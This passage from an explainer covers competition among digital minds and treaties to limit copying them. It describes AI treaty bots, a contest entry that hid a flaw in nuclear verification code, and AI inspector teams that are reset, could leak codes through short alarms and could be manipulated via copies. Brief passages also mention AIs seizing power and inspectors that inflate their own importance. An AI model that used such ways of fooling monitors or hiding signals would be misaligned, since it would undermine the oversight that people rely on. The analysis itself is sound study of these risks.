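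A society that wanted to live less competitively might first have to compete hard until it reached a position it could defend, and only then pursue what it valued. It would need to give up consumption now for benefits far in the future, which Assadi isn't sure people would do. By the time it reached that position, competition might also have changed what its members valued, as earlier sections showed.

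Hanson answered the idea that well-defended nations could limit their own numbers by arguing that even a perfect defence would protect only the people behind it. The Andamanese, for example, kept their islands while farmers took most of the world's good land.

### Putting a number on it

Assadi argues that an evolutionary future is hard to avoid if all three protections are missing. On that assumption, anyone willing to guess at the chances can calculate a minimum probability for it:

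P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if there is no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if there is neither)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that no world government will form. If none does, they give a 60% chance that countries will also fail to coordinate, and if both fail, a 50% chance that defence won't be strong enough. The minimum is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18%. These numbers are invented, and Assadi doesn't recommend any in particular, but wants to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the danger. If the three probabilities are equal, each has to be about 21% or lower to bring the minimum below 1%.

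The calculation leaves out every case in which a protection exists but nobody uses it well. A world government might decide to let wages fall to subsistence, or a treaty might cover weapons and ignore copying. In the example, the chance that at least one protection exists is 82%. If people failed to use it well in a quarter of those cases, the total probability of an evolutionary future would rise from 18% to about 38%. Assadi sets aside the further problem that people could coordinate well and still get a future they didn't want because they couldn't foresee the results of their choices.

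Accounting for other omissions lowers the figure. Humanity might die out, or AIs might seize power, before competition could shape the future. If the chance of that is 10%, Assadi's adjustment reduces 18% to about 16%. The minimum also depends on his assumption that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. If luck or some protection nobody has thought of would prevent one in a fifth of the cases where all three are missing, 18% falls to about 14%.

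New technology might change the second factor most directly, because digital powers may be able to make and enforce treaties that human governments can't.

### Why rivals fail to agree

Suppose two states dispute resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. Both think the first state has a 60% chance of winning. The first can then expect 50 from a war (60 minus 10), and the second can expect 30 (40 minus 10). Any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. Now suppose the first has a secret weapon and knows that its chance is 85%. It won't accept less than 75, but the second still wants at least 30, and these add up to more than 100. They may fight even though both would do better by settling.

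The first state could try to prove its strength, but Assadi points out that this can be dangerous. The United States, for instance, would find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack without revealing something that would help an enemy destroy them. Cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, may eventually help. But Assadi thinks it is far from clear whether technology will help honesty or deception more.

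States that know each other's strength still need a reason to trust each other's promises. If the first state receives 60% of the resources, it may become strong enough to take the rest later. Under a treaty to limit copying, one country could cheat and hope to be too powerful to punish by the time anyone noticed. In the opening example, a country that cheated by doubling every 12 months instead of 18 would be 26% larger than its partner after one year and four times as large after six, so inspectors would have to detect the cheating early.

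One remedy is for each country to deposit a large sum of money in advance and lose it if it cheats. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for climate treaties, and Assadi would extend it to other treaties. The deposit could deter a country that hoped cheating would bring slightly faster growth. It probably wouldn't deter one that expected to dominate the world, since no deposit would be worth as much. Somebody would also have to hold the money where no party could seize it.

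The trust a treaty needs depends on what each state would do if it knew what the other would choose. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if its rival did too, and races only because it expects the rival to race. Suppose a state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. It does better on average by holding back if its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Good inspections could give it that confidence.

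If racing alone were worth 5, though, the state would race whatever its rival did, and inspections would help only if states caught racing were penalized. Copying digital minds might be more like this case. Katzke and Futerman think verification could work for superintelligence partly because a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But digital minds would make up most of the civilian economy, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted digital workers from forbidden ones.

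### Promises in code

Some writers expect advanced AIs to coordinate far better than humans because they could show one another their code. An AI might rewrite itself so that it was certain to keep a promise, then let its rivals check the code. Assadi says that anyone confident that AIs will coordinate this well could reasonably think an evolutionary future very unlikely.

He isn't confident himself. If future AIs resemble today's learned systems on a much larger scale, their code may be about as hard to understand as a human brain. A rival could have a complete list of the numbers in a neural network and still not know what it would do when a treaty became inconvenient. The rival would also need proof that the system it inspected was the one in charge. AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read, and they would have a strong motive to if nobody would trade with them otherwise. But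 an easily readable mind might work less well than an opaque one, in which case the treaty would slow growth.

Two powers could jointly build an AI to enforce an agreement instead of reading each other's minds. Bostrom and Shulman call AIs with this single purpose treaty bots. A treaty bot could judge whether someone had broken the spirit of a complicated deal, which a simple alarm can't do. For many agreements, it would therefore need to be at least as capable as a human. Exact copies of it could keep the same commitment for as long as the treaty lasted.

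It is hard to build a machine that both sides can trust. If they design it together, the more skilled side may hide a flaw that the other can't find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the machine and the more skilled side inspect it. The more skilled side would then have no chance to insert a flaw, and the less skilled side would be less likely to hide one successfully. But the less skilled side might not be able to design a machine that is good enough.

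They also think AI will be better at enforcing agreements than at reaching them. A state that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. If two states each commit to accept nothing less than 70% of the resources, they will never reach a deal.

### The rigged inspection program

Hidden flaws in inspection software are already a practical worry. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write code in the language C that looks innocent to other programmers but secretly misbehaves. In 2015 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction, sponsored a contest about disarmament. In the contest's scenario, two countries had agreed to compare objects with a reference measurement from a trusted object. To protect military secrets, the program making the comparison would report only whether an object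 matched well enough to be a nuclear warhead.

Linus Åkesson won the Underhanded C Contest with a short, readable program. Under conditions that a cheating country could arrange, the program changed how much of the data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real warhead. A country could have dismantled fakes, taken credit for disarming, and kept its weapons. According to NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, there were no standards at the time for writing or reviewing such code, and no consensus on how best to develop software that both sides could trust.

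The contest rewarded the cleverest deception, so we can't infer from it how often real inspectors would be fooled. Assadi, citing Lennart Heim, reports that this trick might have been blocked by a stricter programming language, which lets mathematicians prove what a program will do. Even then, the parties could misunderstand what the proof covered. Still, Åkesson hid his flaw in a few lines that any programmer could read. A treaty bot as capable as a human would probably be vastly larger, and its builders might not fully understand it. AI inspectors would help to search it, but both sides would have them, and the side hiding a flaw could test it against its own inspectors first.

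### Inspectors who forget

Shulman proposed a way for two rival states to inspect each other if each government is staffed by copies from its own trusted superorganism. The governments form joint inspection teams with copies from both, and each team works inside the computers of both countries, observing and testing everyone there for violations. Each government trusts the teams because they include its own copies, so neither side needs to understand the other's minds.

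The host country also has to be sure that foreign inspectors won't steal its secrets. Shulman proposes regularly resetting the team to an earlier saved state, so its members forget what they saw. Everyone could read the team's messages, which would be kept short to make it hard to hide a code in them. Each member would have its own way to alert the outside world, so one side couldn't silence the other's inspectors by outvoting them.

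The team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering, and every member could check the cameras and other sensors it relied on. A hidden flaw like Åkesson's in this program could defeat the scheme even if every inspector was loyal. However, the program would be much simpler than a mind, so both sides would have a better chance of checking it thoroughly than of checking a treaty bot.

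Limiting inspectors to short messages would reduce spying but not end it. A message of 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text, can identify one site out of a million. If an inspector and its government had agreed on a code beforehand, a single alarm could reveal a missile's location. The treaty could make alarms rarer by penalising false ones, but that would also discourage inspectors from reporting honest suspicions.

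The inspectors are also vulnerable because they are identical. Bostrom and Shulman warn that anyone with an exact copy of a digital mind can experiment on it to find its psychological weak points, then use them against every other copy. A host country that stole one inspector could test a million disguises for a hidden data centre on it and use the one that worked. The inspectors couldn't learn from being fooled, because the reset would erase the experience. Their governments could keep changing the saved state, but they would have to test each new version for loyalty again.

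Inspection on this scale would also use a lot of hardware. Shulman says a government could have one monitor for each resident who isn't a monitor. If monitors needed as much computing as the other residents, they would use half of all the computers. The countries in the treaty would then have half as much productive capacity as a country outside it that had no monitors. They would be one doubling behind, or a year if economies doubled every year. Two powers that trusted each other completely might still abandon their limits because a third refused to join.

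Shulman thought the method could be expanded to handle that problem. Each new superorganism would add its own copies to the teams and accept inspection in return, until the members were in effect a single worldwide authority. They would have reason to do this before anyone settled other star systems, because inspectors can't easily reach colonies that are light-years away.

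## How long such control could last and what dangers it brings

The limits have to last, even if every power joins the treaty, inspectors can check every computer that could run a mind, and nobody gains by making more copies than the rules allow. Assadi points out that a world government could rule for a million years before breaking up into rival states, and that would still be only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life. If that time is a billion years, a million years is 0.1% of it.

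Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They call a feature of the world "locked in" once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain. They claim only that such institutions are feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They also assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, as a successful world authority would.

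### Records, founders and watchers

A government that wants to keep a rule for a million years has to preserve it exactly. Suppose it stores the rule in several places, and each year there is a 1% chance that each copy gets a particular bit wrong. Once a year the government compares the copies and corrects any that disagree with the majority. The majority will be wrong about that bit roughly once in 3,400 years with three copies, and roughly once in 82 million years with nine. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the government has to keep them far enough apart that one earthquake or meteor can't destroy them all.

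An exact record doesn't settle what a rule means in circumstances the founders never imagined. Suppose the rule gives each mind one licence, and ten thousand years later two minds merge, work as one for a week and separate again. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the founders' own minds, or AIs that know the founders' intentions in detail, and starting a fresh copy for each hard case. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

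A fresh copy's values have had no time to drift, but the copy has to learn what has changed in the world before it can judge, and learning this might change them. To check for this, the government could tell several copies the facts in different orders and see whether they reach the same verdict. If some idea reliably made loyal minds disloyal, a cautious government could forbid anyone to look into it. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an extreme version of this policy would end progress in philosophy.

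The deaths of leaders have also changed what governments want. Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging.

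Digital rulers might avoid some of those as well. Forethought imagines a Stalin who uploads himself in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with his own copies. Barring outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. That conclusion seems hasty, because Stalin wanted power for himself. Each copy might want the same, and their government might collapse within a year. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a human could come into conflict when each pursues its own happiness. They expect AIs designed for loyalty to be more reliable.

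They also think a dominant institution would have enough resources to watch everybody. They expect AIs to far outnumber humans, so assigning a loyal AI to each human would take up a small part of the economy. With a trillion loyal AIs and 10 billion humans, it would take 1% of the AIs. But if the digital minds have wishes of their own and need watching too, the burden is as heavy as in Shulman's inspection scheme, which has one monitor for each resident.

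Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might last with less control, as long as it stopped anyone from developing weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or leaving for space. That may keep a government in office, but it wouldn't enforce a limit on copying. A few billion illegally copied bookkeepers would push down the wages of legal ones without posing a military threat.

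A government could start out temporary and become permanent later. A Forethought essay describes leaders who can count on ten years in power and use them to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each of these periods. Ten periods add up to more than 10,000 years, but the leaders have only a 35% chance of lasting that long, and their chances keep falling toward zero after that. If they can instead halve the risk each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing power. To have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, they therefore have to keep lowering the risk of losing power as the periods get longer.

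Nobody knows whether a real government could keep halving its risks like that. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about records and outside threats solid, but they are less certain that AIs would keep the same aims as they kept learning. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in in a series of essays about why this could be the most important century, but he later called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*.

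### Cancer and rot

The "mind cancer" described earlier, in which parts of a larger mind multiply at its expense, could also occur in a government, because the minds that enforce the limit on copying are also easy to copy.

Exact copying would remove one cause of evolution among digital minds. Finnveden and colleagues point out that biological diseases evolve through occasional errors in copying genes, and that error correction could bring such errors close to zero in digital minds. Frequent resets would undo much of what a mind picked up after it was copied. But selection can also act on saved states that never change. Suppose a ministry employs two kinds of inspector, and one kind writes reports that make its work sound more important, so managers increase its numbers 1% a year faster than the other kind's. If it starts as one inspector in 10,000, it will make up about two-thirds of the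 inspectors after a thousand years.

Every one of those inspectors would pass a loyalty test. Resetting them would achieve nothing, because the proportions of different kinds of mind have changed while each mind has stayed the same. The government would have to keep the proportions constant as well as the minds, or periodically check whether it needed so many inspectors of that kind.

Hanson expects a more general kind of decay. According to Assadi, he points out that physical objects, software, legal systems and firms all seem to decay with age, as organisms do. Today a firm that decays loses its customers to competitors in better condition. A world government would have no competitors, so its performance could keep getting worse.

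Forethought concludes from the same lack of competitors that worldwide institutions could last longer, since outside pressure is one thing that has made institutions change. History gives this some support. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Hanson and MacAskill could both be right, since a government can become incompetent and still stay in office if nobody can replace it. Caplan went further in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), arguing that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. He added that stagnation might even make it more stable, because officials would find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes were dangerous.

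But a limit on copying needs competent enforcement. In the earlier example, inspectors had to shut down more than half of a hidden lineage's copies every month to make it shrink. If the inspectorate deteriorates until it can't do that, wages will start falling back toward subsistence even though the government is still in power.

The government could watch for this by hiding some copies of its own and counting how many its inspectors found. The officials who ran the test might deteriorate too, but the government could restore the original testers from saved states in any later century and have them repeat the test. They would first have to learn about new hiding places.

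### Settlements that can't wait for instructions

A message between Earth and Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, takes more than four years each way. Suppose a settler there makes one illegal copy, and the number of copies doubles every month. With enough hardware, there would be more than a trillion copies in under three and a half years, before the first report reached Earth. A police ship travelling at half the speed of light would then need almost nine more years to get there.

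The government therefore has to choose settlers it can trust before they leave. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a civilisation that only wants to outlive the Earth could keep to a few neighbouring star systems, where messages take a few years to arrive. They think a civilisation could also spread across the galaxy and stay true to its original values if every expedition carried those values in a stable form. Two branches that met after a long separation could resolve their differences using a procedure both had carried since the start.

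Each expedition the government sends out would have to be extremely reliable. If it sends a million, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning the limits, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. For the government to be 99% sure that none will, the risk for each expedition must be about one in a hundred million.

A single rebel settlement might not matter much if well-defended loyal ones surrounded it, but one at the edge of settled space could send ships to stars that nobody held. Forethought suggests that star systems may be so easy to defend that whoever gets them first can keep them forever, which would protect the rebels' new settlements too.

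Such control might end without a large rebellion, because even a small group could leave for other stars. Forethought estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft, at very close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Finnveden and colleagues therefore say that a dominant institution may have to prevent unauthorised departures, at least until it controls all the resources within reach. They count the departure of many independent groups in different directions as a form of lock-in, because it could permanently prevent worldwide coordination. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes delaying widespread settlement of space and restricting how much anyone can take from it, to keep options open.

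A looser arrangement would be easier to run. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) picture a democratic civilisation with many levels of government spread over countless planets. A few basic rules cover large regions, and the rules get weaker as the region gets bigger. This would suit most kinds of law, since one planet's building code doesn't harm people on another. It wouldn't suit a limit on copying, which has to be strong everywhere a copy could spread from. Such a limit would need strong government over the largest regions, where Goldstein and Salib expect government to be weakest.

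### Burning the cosmic commons

If settlers leave with no common authority, they will compete for the stars. According to Shulman's summary of Hanson's 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, selection among rival colonists could produce colonists who use almost all their resources to colonise faster, leaving very little for lives worth living.

In a race for unclaimed stars, a group can lose every star to a slightly faster one. Suppose two groups leave the same star in the same direction. The stars along their route are ten light-years apart and their ships fly at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes 100 years. One group stops at each star for 100 years, just long enough to build new ships. The other diverts a few of its resources to music and comfortable houses, so it stops for 102 years. It is 1% slower, but it will find the first group already living at every star it reaches.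 In an ordinary market, by contrast, a firm that was 1% less efficient might keep some of its customers.

Near the speed of light, small increases in speed also take a lot of energy. A ship at 99.9% of the speed of light has about three and a half times as much kinetic energy as it does at 99%, but on a journey of 1,000 light-years it arrives only nine years earlier. Hardly anyone would use that much energy just to save nine years, but a colonist may have to if the second to arrive gets nothing. Its rivals will reason the same way, so they may all use the extra energy without gaining on one another.

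Assadi adds that the colonists' goals could change along with their budgets. Whales and dolphins lost their feet after feet stopped being useful. Colonists could likewise lose any goal that didn't help them reproduce and claim more space, until the universe belonged mostly to agents whose main goal was to reproduce.

How much colonists would burn depends on whether burning more keeps giving them an advantage. If an hour of sunlight, about 0.01% of what the sun gives off in a year, is enough to reach the whole galaxy at nearly the highest possible speed, colonists who burned everything would arrive hardly any earlier than colonists who burned an hour's worth and lived well on the rest. But Forethought's estimate covers only launching small spacecraft. The race might instead depend on how quickly settlers could build factories when they arrived, or on how much energy they needed for weapons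 to keep a star, and nobody knows how much of a star's output those would take.

Rivals could also gain from a deal. Goldstein and Salib argue that even civilisations that only want as many resources as possible have reasons to trade, since one might be better at designing engines and another at turning matter into computers. Delay hurts both of them, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying more of it out of reach. They could share their designs, divide the stars between them and fly at 99% of the speed of light. But they would have to agree before they left and find a way to enforce the deal from light-years away.

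### Colonists who can wait

The previous section mentioned societies that compete hard until they are safe and only then pursue what they value. Shulman's 2012 post *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* presented this as a reason for hope about space, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed the argument in 2013. A mind that loves music can build the same ships as a mind that cares only about expansion, leave on the same day, and start playing music when the race is over. Selection can't favour either mind while both behave the same way.

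This works only if the music lover is exceptionally patient. As the first section explained, the resources that settlers can reach grow at most with the cube of time, so in year t of the expansion they grow by a fraction of about 3/t a year. That is 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.0003% in year 1,000,000. Suppose a mind can turn resources into music at a constant rate, but values music 0.1% less for each year it has to wait. After about 3,000 years, the extra resources no longer make up for the wait, so it will do best to stop expanding, and a mind that is indifferent to waiting will take the remaining stars.

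If Shulman and Christiano are right, competition selects for patience and has no effect on other values. This is a serious reply to the claim that colonists would end up caring only about colonies. It is less reassuring about which values would survive, because a sadist could be as patient as anyone else. The future would then depend heavily on what the first colonists wanted.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, was more sceptical in his 2013 essay *The Future of Darwinism*. One reason for doubt is that a colonist could accidentally lose its love of music over a million years of not acting on it. It would still fly just as fast, so the race wouldn't eliminate that colonist. It might even have a tiny advantage, since it would no longer have to store and check a value it wasn't using. Good error correction could prevent the loss, and its burden might be too small to affect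 the race.

A harder problem is that the race has to end before the colonists can start playing. If attackers always have the advantage, it may never be safe to stop competing. Even if the colonists do stop, they might have to start again later, because the same problem returns whenever civilisations from two different planets meet, a point Assadi reports from Finnveden.

### The same inspectors under a tyrant

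A single authority could prevent that race, but it would need a great deal of power. Shulman says a government could use the monitoring he proposed to uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The inspectors would be equally reliable in either case, since they keep the loyalties of their saved state.

Caplan feared a global totalitarian state more than a national one partly because it would have no neighbours. According to Finnveden and colleagues, he thought members of the Soviet communist party lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Under a world state, even the rulers would have no such evidence that a better life was possible.

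Forethought expects that a dictator who could design his digital subjects would make them support him. He wouldn't have to spy on them, so his rule might not look like tyranny. Forethought also suggests that anyone who becomes a global dictator is unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. Tyranny could also begin without a world government. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but severe case in which AGI concentrates the global economy so much that democratic institutions break down.

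Goldstein and Salib think writers on lock-in pay too little attention to politics. AIs that work for a ruler may have their own aims, and if they are very poor, they may want him to share the wealth. He would then have to bargain with them, as past elites bargained with people who might revolt. This point holds for AIs whose aims their makers didn't fully control, but AIs that passed the tests described above would not make such demands. Goldstein and Salib also object that arguments for lock-in assume a single institution with uncontested dominance. That is a strong assumption in general, but a strict worldwide limit on copying might require such an institution.

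They also argue that democracy becomes more valuable as lock-in becomes easier. Even if voters don't know which policy is best, they can stop a bad one from lasting forever by noticing that things are going badly and removing whoever is in charge. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compatible approach, in which an institution resists all changes except those made through a few processes its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

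Limits on copying are an awkward case for this approach, because voters can't easily reverse the effects of repealing them. Suppose voters abolish the limit, the supply of hardware doubles every year, and new minds fill all of it. By the next election, four years later, there are 16 times as many minds. Voters can then restore the limit for new copies, but they can't return to the old population without deleting 15 of every 16 minds, many of which may have votes. The founders might therefore bar voters from changing the limit, but then voters couldn't correct it if the founders got it wrong.

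Keeping the enforcers loyal could also cause great harm. A government founded to protect digital minds from harsh competition could end up treating its own inspectors worse than any employer would. Finnveden and colleagues explain that testers could learn what a digital mind really wants by holding thousands of conversations with copies of it, putting some copies under extreme stress and giving others simulated drugs. They acknowledge that such methods would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human.

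Assadi takes these dangers as a reason for caution about trying to stop competition at all. He uses the term "value erosion", from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, for a future that competition makes drastically worse than it could have been. He measures how much good an effort to prevent it could do as

tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given the effort)

and suspects that the difference is small. If competition really does shape history more than anyone's decisions do, a decision to stop it is unlikely to work.

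Trying to create a world government could also make permanent tyranny more likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the effort would lower the chance of value erosion from 40% to 20% but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 2% to 12%. It would then prevent value erosion in 20 cases out of 100 and bring about tyranny in 10, so it would be worth making only if tyranny is less than twice as bad as value erosion. Assadi leaves open how bad a future shaped by competition would be, so he can't say whether the effort would be worthwhile.

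He thinks encouraging agreements among several powers may be more promising than creating a world government. People under a bad government would then still have other countries to compare it with. But each power could leave the agreement and start copying again.
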